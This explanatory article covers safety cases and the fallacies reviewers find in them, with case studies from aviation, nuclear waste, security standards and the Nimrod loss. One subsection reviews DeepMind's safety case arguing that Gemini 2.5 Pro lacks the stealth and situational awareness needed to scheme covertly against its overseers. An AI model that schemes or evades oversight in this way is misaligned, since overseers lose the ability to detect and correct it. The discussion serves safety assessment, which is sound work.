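# Fallacies in safety arguments and how well reviewers detect them

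## What is a safety argument, and how can its reasoning go wrong?

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Organisations write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill many people. The safety argument is the reasoning in the case that links the evidence (test reports, calculations, inspection records) to the claim of safety. That reasoning can contain mistakes even when all the evidence is accurate, and reviewers have to catch them.

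In Britain the practice replaced detailed rules. Before 1974 each industry had its own workplace safety regulations, mostly written in response to past accidents, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set goals and left organisations to work out how to meet them. After an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations that made safety cases compulsory offshore. Cullen saw the safety case first as a way for the operator to show itself that its activities were safe, and only then as part of its discussions with the regulator.

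The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the safety case, often with help from consultants. A regulator, sometimes alongside an independent adviser, reviews it and decides whether the system may enter or stay in service, and under what limits. This arrangement is awkward in British military aviation because the Ministry of Defence both creates the risk and regulates it. The ministry keeps its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, organisationally separate so that nobody who prepares an argument also approves it.

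The evidence for a complicated system can be vast, so engineers usually write a safety case report, a shorter document that sets out the argument with references to the evidence. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, has stressed that a safety case needs both, since the argument explains the evidence and would be unfounded without it.

The explicit argument is also the main novelty of safety cases. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) contrasts them with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. Those guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for them, so an engineer can meet every objective without seeing why doing so should make the aeroplane safe. A safety case includes the reasoning, so a reviewer can dispute it.

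### A small invented example

Suppose a bus company installs a motorised sliding gate at the entrance to a depot and has to argue that the gate is safe. It could write the argument as ordinary prose, but many engineers would draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that shows a safety argument as a tree of goals, strategies and evidence. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and sits in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how lower goals support a higher one, and an item of evidence is a "solution", in a circle. From the top down, the company's diagram would contain:

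- **Goal:** The gate is acceptably safe for use at the depot entrance.
  - **Strategy:** Argue that the company looked properly for hazards and dealt with those it found.
    - **Goal:** The search for hazards was adequate.
      - **Solution:** Minutes of a workshop at which drivers, maintenance staff and the installer listed the gate's hazards.
    - **Goal:** Every hazard on the list is under control.
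      - **Solution:** A report of 200 trials in which the closing gate touched a post and reversed every time.
      - **Solution:** An engineer's inspection of the rail and end stops that keep the gate from falling.

Arrows run down from each goal to whatever supports it. Everything above the three solutions is argument, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim".

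The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation from the consultancy Adelard that separates each claim from the argument and evidence that support it. Rushby notes that the two differ mostly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, though CAE emphasizes a written justification for each step more, and GSN the overall structure. In CAE, the bus company might have to write a paragraph on why one workshop counts as an adequate search.

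The company could follow the rules of either notation perfectly and still make a terrible argument. Graydon explains in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that a notation can restrict which elements may connect to which while leaving the text inside them almost unconstrained.

### Why most safety arguments are inductive

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, and no later discovery can change that unless it shows that a premise is false. In an inductive argument, true premises only make the conclusion likely.

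Graydon's standard example of an inductive step is at the top of the gate diagram. The premises are that someone has looked adequately for hazards and that "all identified hazards are acceptably managed". The conclusion is that all hazards are acceptably managed. An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would refute the conclusion without disproving either premise.

Let $H$ be the set of all hazards that the gate poses and $I$ the set that the workshop listed. The company has evidence that it controls every hazard in $I$, but it wants to conclude that it controls every hazard in $H$. This follows only if $H \subseteq I$, meaning that the workshop missed nothing. Suppose that in a power cut the staff disconnect the motor and push the gate by hand, and that it can then roll away from them on the depot's sloping drive. If nobody raised this at the workshop, the runaway gate is in $H$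 but not in $I$, and the argument does not cover it.

If the company reworded the first premise to "the workshop identified all hazards", the conclusion would follow strictly. But Graydon points out that such a rewording only moves the induction elsewhere. The company would then have to infer from the workshop minutes that the list is complete, and minutes can only show who attended, what method they used and how long they looked.

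The evidence from the trials is inductive too. A gate with a 1% chance of failing to reverse at each closing would still pass 200 trials in a row about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). So the report makes it less likely that the gate is dangerous, but doesn't rule it out.

Reviewing a safety argument is therefore harder than checking a proof. Rushby observes that logic provides the standard for judging deductive arguments, but there is no generally accepted method for judging inductive ones. The conclusion of a safety case almost never strictly follows from its premises, so pointing this out is not a useful objection. The reviewer has to look for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them) and then judge whether the remaining support is strong enough for the decision. Rushby also warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour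 evidence for what one already believes.

### False evidence, missing evidence and faulty steps

The gate argument could fail because a piece of evidence is false. Suppose the technicians ran 20 trials and somebody typed 200. The reasoning from the report to the claim is unchanged, but the report is wrong. A gate with the one-in-100 fault would pass 20 trials about 82% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the safety case is unlikely to discover the error. Someone has to look at the test log or talk to the technicians.

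Evidence can also be missing. Suppose the workshop also listed the hazard that a person reaching through the bars could catch an arm as the gate slides past its post, but neither the trials nor the inspection dealt with it. Engineers call this an assurance deficit, a gap in evidence or knowledge that limits how far anyone can trust a safety claim. A patient reviewer can find this one from the documents alone, by comparing the listed hazards with the evidence.

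Suppose the technicians did run 200 trials, the gate did reverse every time, and the workshop's list has no loose ends. The trials used a steel post, which squashes the pressure-sensitive strip on the edge of the gate at once. A child's arm gives way, so the gate may press hard on it before the strip responds. Every sentence in the report is true, but the step from "the gate reverses when it hits a steel post" to "the gate will not crush a person" is a mistake. A reviewer could spot this without leaving the office, but only by asking what the trials were evidence of, and probably only with some knowledge of how such strips work.

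Missing evidence and a faulty step can be hard to tell apart. The steel post example could equally be described as missing evidence, because nobody ran trials with a soft object. A reasonable way to decide is to look at what the company concluded. If it wrote that it had not yet tested the gate with a soft object, it acknowledged the gap. But it took a faulty step if it wrote that the trials showed the gate to be safe for pedestrians, because its evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

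### Formal and informal fallacies

Philosophers divide faulty steps according to what a reader needs to know in order to see the fault. Logic, as Rushby explains, treats reasoning separately from subject matter: from "A implies B" and "A", anyone may conclude B, whatever A and B stand for. A formal fallacy breaks a rule of this sort, so the flaw is visible in the form of the argument alone, whatever its terms mean. Here is one about the gate:

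> If the pressure strip works, the gate reverses when it touches the post. The gate reversed when it touched the post. Therefore the pressure strip works.

The pattern is "if A then B; B; therefore A", which fails as a deduction whatever A and B are, so a reader could find the error without knowing anything about gates. Here, the motor's overload switch might have reversed the gate while the strip did nothing.

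An informal fallacy is a flaw that shows only when one knows what the argument's terms and evidence mean. Compare:

> Every gate that leaves the factory is a tested gate. A tested gate reverses when it touches a person. Therefore every gate that leaves the factory reverses when it touches a person.

The argument has a valid form, in which all A are B and all B are C, so all A are C. But suppose that at the factory "tested" means that a worker switched the motor on and watched the gate move, while in the second sentence it means that the gate passed a contact trial. Logicians call this mistake, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument, equivocation. A proof checker, software that checks only whether each step obeys formal rules, would accept the argument if whoever translated it into symbols used one symbol for both kinds of testing.

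The steel-post mistake is also informal. A reader has to know something about arms and pressure strips to spot it, because the form of the argument doesn't reveal it.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel, most likely from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had met a hot-air duct inside the fuselage, and that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger in time to prevent the loss. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced a safety case between 2001 and 2005, but those involved widely assumed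 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This inductive step was poor because the aircraft had changed during those years. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 they added another air-conditioning system, which drew hot air through the duct, and in about 1989 they added permanent refuelling equipment, so no Nimrod had a 30-year record with all three. The safety case also contained false evidence. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, it said that the area of the fire had a detection and suppression system, which did not exist there, and that the duct was in use only during engine start, when hot air routinely passed through it in flight.

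Any reader could have seen much of what was missing. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, signed the work off, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off, without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that none of the personnel or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to draw up the case. The loss is therefore strong evidence that people can sign off a safety case without reviewing it, but much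 weaker evidence about how many flaws an attentive reviewer would miss. Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended beyond the Nimrod. He complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, and quoted a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

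## What flaws have reviewers found in real safety cases?

Some researchers have gone through real safety arguments step by step, unlike the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case, and have published the flaws they found. The arguments concern air traffic, radioactive waste, the security of computer products and a large language model.

### The 2006 study of three safety cases

While studying accidents, engineers at the University of Virginia and NASA's Langley Research Center came to suspect that faulty inferences are common in safety arguments. To test this, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, searched for industrial safety arguments that anyone could read. They found eight, from air traffic management, car engineering, commuter rail, electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and radioactive waste storage. They kept three,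 because the layout of these three let people without expert knowledge follow the reasoning:

- Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, had argued that aircraft could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. This is the Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums (RVSM) Pre-Implementation Safety Case.
- Nagra, the Swiss cooperative for radioactive waste disposal, had argued that a repository in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in northern Switzerland, would meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.
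- A preliminary study had sketched how Eurocontrol might argue that European airspace would stay as safe under one air traffic organisation as it was under many.

Two members of the team, both with at least a basic knowledge of fallacies from philosophy, read all three cases separately. Each highlighted any step that looked faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes, which overlapped little, and agreed on which ones described real fallacies. They read 22 pages of bulleted prose in the Swiss case. They read only the Goal Structuring Notation diagrams in the two aviation cases, nine pages for vertical separation and two for the whole airspace.

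They ended up with 45 flaws of seven kinds, which they named after the categories in T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Vertical separation | Waste repository | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The evidence does not bear on the claim above it | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous or misleading | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
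| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts from the point | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument lacks evidence that it needs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | The evidence is too thin for the claim | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The evidence supports a different claim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Composition | The whole inherits a property from its parts without further argument | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
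| **All kinds** | | **29** | **2** | **14** | **45** |

The table's largest count for any kind of flaw, 16 cases of wrong reasons, is a little misleading because 15 of them are the same inference, repeated by Eurocontrol. Counting that inference once would reduce the flaws in the vertical separation case from 29 to 15 and the overall total to 31, and would make unclear language the most common kind. However, an author who repeats a bad step 15 times leaves 15 claims without proper support and has to repair each of them.

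### Premises about something else

In its argument for reduced separation, Eurocontrol claimed that there was "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of flight crew training was valid, and offered four premises in support. Greenwell and colleagues found that only one of them concerned validity. The other three were that various aspects of the training programme had been specified.

Training can be completely specified and still be inadequate. Suppose a document fixes the length of the course, the syllabus and the pass mark, but the syllabus leaves out what a crew should do when an altimeter fails. Every premise about specification would still be true. The claim of validity therefore needs different evidence, such as simulator results from crews who had taken the course.

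This kind of mistake is probably easy to make and to overlook, because the premises are on the right topic and may well be true. A reader who sees four boxes about training under a claim about training has no obvious reason to question the step. Eurocontrol could have repaired it by adding evidence of validity, or by weakening the claim to say only that a training design existed, but the weaker claim would have given less support to the claims higher up the tree.

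### "Conservative" without the evidence

Nobody can know exactly how a rock formation will behave for ten million years, so Nagra dealt with uncertainty partly by choosing assumptions that should make the repository look more dangerous than it is. In the text the reviewers read, Nagra wrote that it treated uncertainties with "a pessimistic or conservative approach", but gave no evidence that the approach was conservative.

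A claim that an assumption is cautious needs support because the assumption can be pessimistic in one respect and optimistic in another. For example, fast-flowing groundwater can carry radioactive material to the surface sooner, but can also dilute it. Readers need to see the calculation to know whether assuming fast flow is cautious.

The reviewers made a similar complaint about the choice of scenarios. Nagra had left this to a panel of experts, and the reviewers wanted to see which scenarios the panel had rejected and why. Without that record, a critic could say that one expert had proposed an important scenario and the rest had dropped it. The reviewers also noticed that Nagra had considered only future human intrusion that used present-day technology or moderate developments of it. They admitted that it is hard to see how to avoid this assumption, though unforeseen inventions might make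 the analysis worthless.

Nagra had assessed how much bias its conservative assumptions introduced, going through the modelling approach for each case in a chapter of *Technical Report NTB 02-06*, which accompanies the main safety report. So the flaw may have been more a missing reference than missing work. The argument as written is still flawed, because readers of a safety case report must be able to trace each claim to its evidence, but a missing reference is much easier to fix.

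Both reviewers thought the Swiss case was the most convincing of the three, and specialists were satisfied with it too. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) organised an international peer review at the request of the Swiss Federal Office of Energy. Switzerland's Commission for Nuclear Waste Management (KNE) examined the geological data in depth and concluded that Nagra had demonstrated a suitable site. According to Nagra's *Feasibility of safe deep disposal of high-level waste in Switzerland confirmed*, the federal safety authorities' reviews between 2003 and 2005 were also positive.

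### Safe regions and the borders between them

The whole-airspace study contained two arguments for the claim that "the airspace is safe". One covered the geographic areas in turn and the other covered the rules for the whole airspace. Neither addressed what happens between areas, for instance when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. The reviewers classed both as fallacies of composition.

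Write $S(r_i)$ for "region $r_i$ is safe when one looks only at the traffic inside it". An argument by regions establishes

$$S(r_1) \wedge S(r_2) \wedge \dots \wedge S(r_n).$$

This does not make the whole airspace safe. One controller could clear an aircraft to cross a border eastwards at 35,000 feet while the controller on the other side clears another to cross westwards at the same height and place. Each region would have only one aircraft near the border, so each controller would have obeyed the separation rules. The argument also needs a claim $T(r_i, r_j)$ that handovers are safe for every pair of regions with a common border, and a similar claim for borders with airspace outside the system.

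The missing claims here are easy to state once somebody has thought of them, and they may be easy to support, since controllers have procedures for handovers. The diagram had no place for them because a tree that divides a system into parts gives each part its own branch, and an interaction between two parts belongs to neither.

### The limits of these findings

Greenwell and colleagues judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. A flaw on their list means that a claim lacks proper support at the point where it appears in the argument. The claim could still be true; the training of European flight crews, for example, may have been excellent.

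Their sample doesn't show how common flaws are in safety cases generally. They chose the three cases for readability, and all came from an early stage of a project. Eurocontrol's two were preliminary. The team acknowledged this but thought the flaws worth finding before anyone put the plans into practice. Nagra's *Project Opalinus Clay Safety Report* (2002) was a demonstration that disposal was feasible. The team also didn't count the sound steps, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 45 flaws.

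The reviewers found 43 of the 45 flaws in 11 pages of diagrams and only two in 22 pages of prose. The diagrams may explain this difference, but the Swiss case may instead have been better argued. The main text of the vertical separation case was also prose, with the diagram in an appendix, so some of the support that the reviewers found missing could have been in pages they did not review.

Nor did the reviewers know much about aviation or geology, and a specialist may notice other things. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin had separately attacked the vertical separation case. His main worry was the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. As AVweb's *RVSM May Not Be Safe* reports, he thought that a separation of 1,000 feet left too little room for such manoeuvres. Ladkin, in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety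 Case*, describes a calculation that Eurocontrol should have made. It would sort encounters between aircraft into types $T_1, T_2, \dots$, estimate the risk $R(T_i)$ of each type with ACAS in use and its relative frequency $P(T_i)$, and then show that the overall risk

$$\sum_i R(T_i)\,P(T_i)$$

is below the target.

Eurocontrol's managers told Ladkin that he had misunderstood the argument and that a research project had already done this calculation. He read the project's reports and found a simulation based on a couple of days of radar data, but not the calculation. The managers had also cited a hazard assessment, but it covered only encounters between two aircraft, and one of the real incidents Ladkin had raised was a chain reaction among several.

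He also objected that Eurocontrol had far too little data to claim a rate of one collision in every 200 to 400 million flight hours. Ladkin reckoned that supporting such a figure statistically takes roughly that many hours of data. Eurocontrol handled about 8 million flights a year and expected 10 million soon. At two hours per flight, it would need 10 to 20 years of records, and it had at most a couple. Two years at 8 million flights a year is 32 million flight hours. If the true rate were one collision in every 20 million hours, ten times worse than the less demanding end of the claim, there would still be about a 20% chance of no collision in two years ($e^{-32/20} \approx 0.20$).

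Eurocontrol rejected the criticism and, according to AVweb, denied that it had overlooked data or made its collision forecast too optimistic. It later developed a post-implementation safety case, which the ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, cites as an example of its approach. The dispute was about incidents, simulations and traffic figures. A reviewer could find the fault in the training argument by reading one page of the diagram, but would have needed to know about recent incidents to ask about chain reactions.

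### An outside review of an AI safety case

AI developers have started to write safety cases too. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims are. This avoided the difficult task of proving that the model has good aims.

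*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people from outside DeepMind reviewed the safety case, each for about a day a week over three months. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

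DeepMind's argument has two branches. In the first, it claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both "top human-level stealth", the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and "basic situational awareness", a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. In the second, it claims that the model lacks at least one of the two. With $H$ for "the model causes severe harm", $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument is

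$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

This form is valid, and a proof checker would accept it. Any error must be in the premises, in the meaning of the terms, or in the steps from the test results to the premises.

Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then compared the argument's structure with the rules of the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. Next, two members took one branch each, looked for defeaters at every element, and criticised each other's results. Many of the later findings were already in the members' combined notes from the first reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety work had noticed more.

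#### The incomplete top claim

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model had misaligned aims. X and Y are placeholders, although the evidence concerns particular versions of particular models. The text is about harm through scheming, but the claim, read literally, also covers accidents and misuse. The claim is also stronger than DeepMind's abstract, which says the model was "almost certainly incapable".

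"Deployment Y" is especially unclear. DeepMind described it as internal deployment, which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products that billions of people rely on. The reviewers couldn't judge how much confidence the case needed without knowing which was meant. They recommended that DeepMind narrow the claim or add arguments for everything the broad wording covers.

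#### Undefined terms

DeepMind did not precisely define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". In another paper, it had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues needed a threshold to continue, so they set their own at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

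They then looked for counterexamples to one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They named a case at the bank Société Générale and two others they thought especially clear. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

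The CrowdStrike outage is a problem for the claim as DeepMind worded it, although it was an accident and DeepMind was mainly thinking of sabotage. But the Knight Capital loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had complained that the term was undefined, but they did not apply their own definition consistently.

#### Missing justification for steps

The rules of CAE require a "side-warrant" for each step, a statement of why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. DeepMind's diagram had no side-warrants, and it attached evidence directly to claims. For example, DeepMind placed the test tasks under the claim that they reflect the stealth a model would need for scheming in the real world, without arguing why the tasks reflect it.

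Some of the evidence did not match its description. DeepMind supported the claim about human oversight with what it called "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company. They regarded this as an intuitive analogy.

DeepMind also cited "expert consensus" that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. One of the two cited sources argues that awareness makes deception possible, but it also discusses failures that don't require awareness. Together, the sources supported at most the weaker point that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

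The reviewers also criticised the "or" in the second branch, because the guidance for CAE discourages arguments that rest on showing only one of two things. This complaint is weaker as a point of logic. If a model needs both abilities to do severe harm, then showing that it lacks either is enough. If DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth, and independently 90% sure that it lacked awareness, it could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. But two of the reviewers' defeaters are that a model with only one of the abilities might still do severe harm. If they are right, the first premise has to become $H \Rightarrow (S \vee A)$, and DeepMind must show that the model lacks both. The same figures would then give only 81% confidence. So the problem is mostly with the first premise, and the recommended change from "or" to "and" follows from correcting that premise.

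#### Unresolved defeaters

The published list contains 20 defeaters, and the reviewers marked half as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that AI agents may act too fast for human overseers, that companies may have economic reasons to supervise agents less closely than employees, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

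Listing doubts openly is good practice, and it saved the reviewers work. But a decision-maker also needs to know whether and how each doubt was resolved. DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case was incomplete, and that nobody could sensibly assess confidence in its top claim until the defeaters were addressed.

One of the defeaters the reviewers added is that DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, whereas people in a company would use it with software tools, stored memory, monitoring and human reviewers. The model's capabilities alone are evidence of what the whole system can do, but the case contains no argument connecting the two.

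#### DeepMind's part, and how much weight the review bears

DeepMind had limited involvement in the review. It explained the intent of the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood from this explanation that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They report no point-by-point reply from DeepMind to their findings.

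Barrett and colleagues were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is much stricter. An undefined threshold is a serious gap in a document used to authorise a dangerous system, but fairly normal in a research paper testing a method. They praised DeepMind for the safety case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

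The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. This probably helped them find more flaws, but it also makes some weak objections likely. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped create the assurance method it used, so it is unsurprising that departures from the method count heavily. The incomplete top claim and the unsupported oversight claim would be flaws under any method. The missing side-warrants are partly a matter of notation, since an author could justify the same steps in ordinary prose.

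### The argument inside a security standard

A standard can contain a flawed argument that no one has written down. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, lists the evidence that developers and evaluators must produce. Buyers then infer that a product that passes is secure. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) drew this inference as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, keeping the standard's own wording where they could. Graydon then criticised the argument one fragment at a time, using the list of fallacies from the 2006 study as one of his aids. The case study, including drawing the diagram, took one researcher several weeks.

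He noted 173 issues. The two authors worried that some might come from their reconstruction rather than the standard, so he checked each against the original text and threw out 52, or 30%. Of the remaining 121, 60 involved missing or inadequate evidence and 28 involved misleading or inadequate explanations of what the evidence was for. Most of the other 33 involved vague wording.

Some of these closely resemble the flaws in the safety cases. At the higher levels of assurance, developers must use programming tools that are "well-defined", meaning clearly and completely documented. This requirement is meant to exclude incorrect tools, but clear documentation shows only what a tool should do. The tool may do something else, just as a well-specified training course may teach the wrong things. Developers must also supply source code that the product could be built from, but nothing they have to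 provide fully establishes that they built the delivered product from that code. If they didn't, every test and review of the code is irrelevant.

Undefined terms in the standard also caused trouble. At some levels, an analysis must show that all the interfaces to a product's security functions "have been tested", but the standard does not define "tested". The search for vulnerabilities must be "focused" at one level and "methodical" at higher ones, and the standard does not define those terms either. Two evaluators could therefore do very different amounts of work and both comply.

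Graydon recorded an issue whenever he thought that extra evidence could raise confidence at a reasonable cost. This is a judgement about engineering and money, so the total of 121 issues is not a count of fallacies. He had no particular expertise in security, and he left out a companion document that clarifies some of the terms. But the standard had already been through several rounds of review and revision, so the study is good evidence that flaws can survive ordinary review.

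### Which flaws recur

Missing evidence is the only flaw that reviewers found in all four fields. It accounts for both flaws in the waste repository case and about half of the issues in the security standard, and it appears in both aviation cases and throughout the review of DeepMind's case. Some caution is needed, because a reviewer can ask for more evidence for almost anything. Nagra had also put supporting analysis in another report, and DeepMind may have unpublished internal documents, so an outside reader can't always tell whether the authors skipped the work or just didn't cite it.

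In aviation, security and AI, reviewers found both unclear terms and true evidence used to support the wrong claim. These findings are more reliable than findings of missing evidence, because a reader can confirm them from the argument alone. A specification of flight-crew training doesn't prove that the training works, whatever unpublished documents exist. Similarly, an unpublished definition of "severe harm" wouldn't help someone who has to decide from the published case whether to trust it.

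The mistake of arguing from parts to a whole appeared in the airspace study and, in a different form, in the DeepMind case, which relied on tests of a model in place of tests of everything around it. Graydon and Kelly did not report it for the security standard, but they had left out the standard's section on products assembled from separately evaluated components, where one would expect to find it.

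## How does the list of 33 safety-argument fallacies work?

Greenwell and colleagues found 45 flaws in three safety cases, then drew up a list of 33 fallacies for people who write or review safety arguments but may have no training in logic. Each entry has a short name, a definition, and examples from safety engineering with an explanation. They sorted the entries into eight categories so that a reviewer could look up the few that might apply to a passage without learning all 33.

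### From 339 entries to 33

The team started from five general catalogues of fallacies, by T. Edward Damer, Gary Curtis, Bradley Dowden, Madsen Pirie and Trudy Govier. The catalogues had 339 entries in total, though many fallacies appeared in more than one. The table shows what the team removed from each.

| | Damer | Curtis | Dowden | Pirie | Govier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 60 | 65 | 107 | 75 | 32 | 339 |
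| Emotional appeals | −7 | −3 | −9 | −4 | −2 | −25 |
| Malicious fallacies | −9 | −8 | −15 | −11 | −4 | −47 |
| Formal fallacies | −7 | −19 | −8 | −11 | −3 | −48 |
| Causal fallacies | −4 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −12 |
| Other exclusions | −7 | −11 | −32 | −16 | −3 | −69 |
| Near-duplicates merged | −8 | −3 | −12 | −9 | −2 | −34 |
| Entries left | 18 | 20 | 28 | 23 | 15 | 104 |

The team assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals, such as frightening the reader, and no malicious fallacies, which involve deliberate deception. They classed the straw man, which misrepresents a view in order to refute it, as malicious. They removed formal fallacies because a computer can check any purely deductive argument once it is written in symbols, and causal fallacies because safety arguments seldom try to establish that one event caused another.

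Two authors then separately reviewed the rest and removed entries they thought unlikely to occur in a safety argument. For example, "refuting the example" arises only when someone attacks another person's argument, which people writing safety cases rarely do. The team merged the remaining 104 entries, which overlapped heavily, into 33.

They took the overlap as a sign that philosophers broadly agree on which fallacies people commit. But five catalogues of everyday arguments could still all omit a mistake peculiar to engineering. The catalogues also change. Dowden's catalogue, *Fallacies* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, now has 231 names, some of which refer to the same mistake. Dowden concedes that the contents of such a list are somewhat arbitrary.

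The final list looks like this:

| Category | What the author of the argument does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Uses the claim to support itself, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true | Circular argument; circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Includes so much irrelevant material that it could distract readers from a weakly supported claim | Irrelevant premise; verbose argument |
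| Fallacious appeals | Cites an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison as evidence | Appeal to common practice; appeal to improper or anonymous authority; appeal to money; appeal to novelty; association fallacy; genetic fallacy |
| Mathematical fallacies | Makes a common mistake about probability or statistics | Faith in probability; gambler's fallacy; insufficient sample size; pseudo-precision; unrepresentative sample |
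| Unsupported assertions | States a claim without evidence | Arguing from ignorance; unjustified comparison; unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | Shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds generally | False dichotomy; damning the alternatives; destroying the rule; destroying the exception; correlation implies causation |
| Omission of key evidence | Leaves out evidence that an otherwise complete argument needs | Omission of key evidence; fallacious composition; fallacious division; ignoring available counter-evidence; oversimplification |
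| Linguistic fallacies | Uses misleading wording that invites an unjustified conclusion | Ambiguity; equivocation; suppressed quantification; vacuous explanation; vagueness |

Greenwell and colleagues published one full entry, for arguing from ignorance, and left most of the other definitions to separate documentation. However, most of the fallacies' names are standard in logic.

### Circles, distractions and appeals

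Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give an example of a circular argument. An author claims that a system is safe because its development process met a standard, and that the process met the standard because the system is safe. The circularity is obvious when the two claims are side by side, but in a long safety case they may be many pages apart and worded differently. A circular definition can be harder to notice. Suppose an engineer defines a "safe state" as whatever state a controller enters after a fault, and claims that the controller always enters a safe state after a fault. This would be true of any controller, even one that responded to a fault by opening every valve in the plant.

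A diversionary argument for a train's brakes might spend ten pages on the manufacturer's quality awards and one line on stopping distances. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that irrelevant evidence cannot itself contribute to a system failure. It is dangerous because it distracts a reviewer into accepting an argument that is too weak.

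Fallacious appeals often borrow an authority from another field. Yuan and colleagues note that the authority in a safety argument may be a person, a committee, a standard, "best practice" or the system's pedigree. For example, an author might cite a standard for office equipment as evidence that an electric pump will not ignite petrol vapour. The other appeals similarly rely on what other companies do, a high price, newness, or where a product or idea came from.

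### Mistakes with numbers

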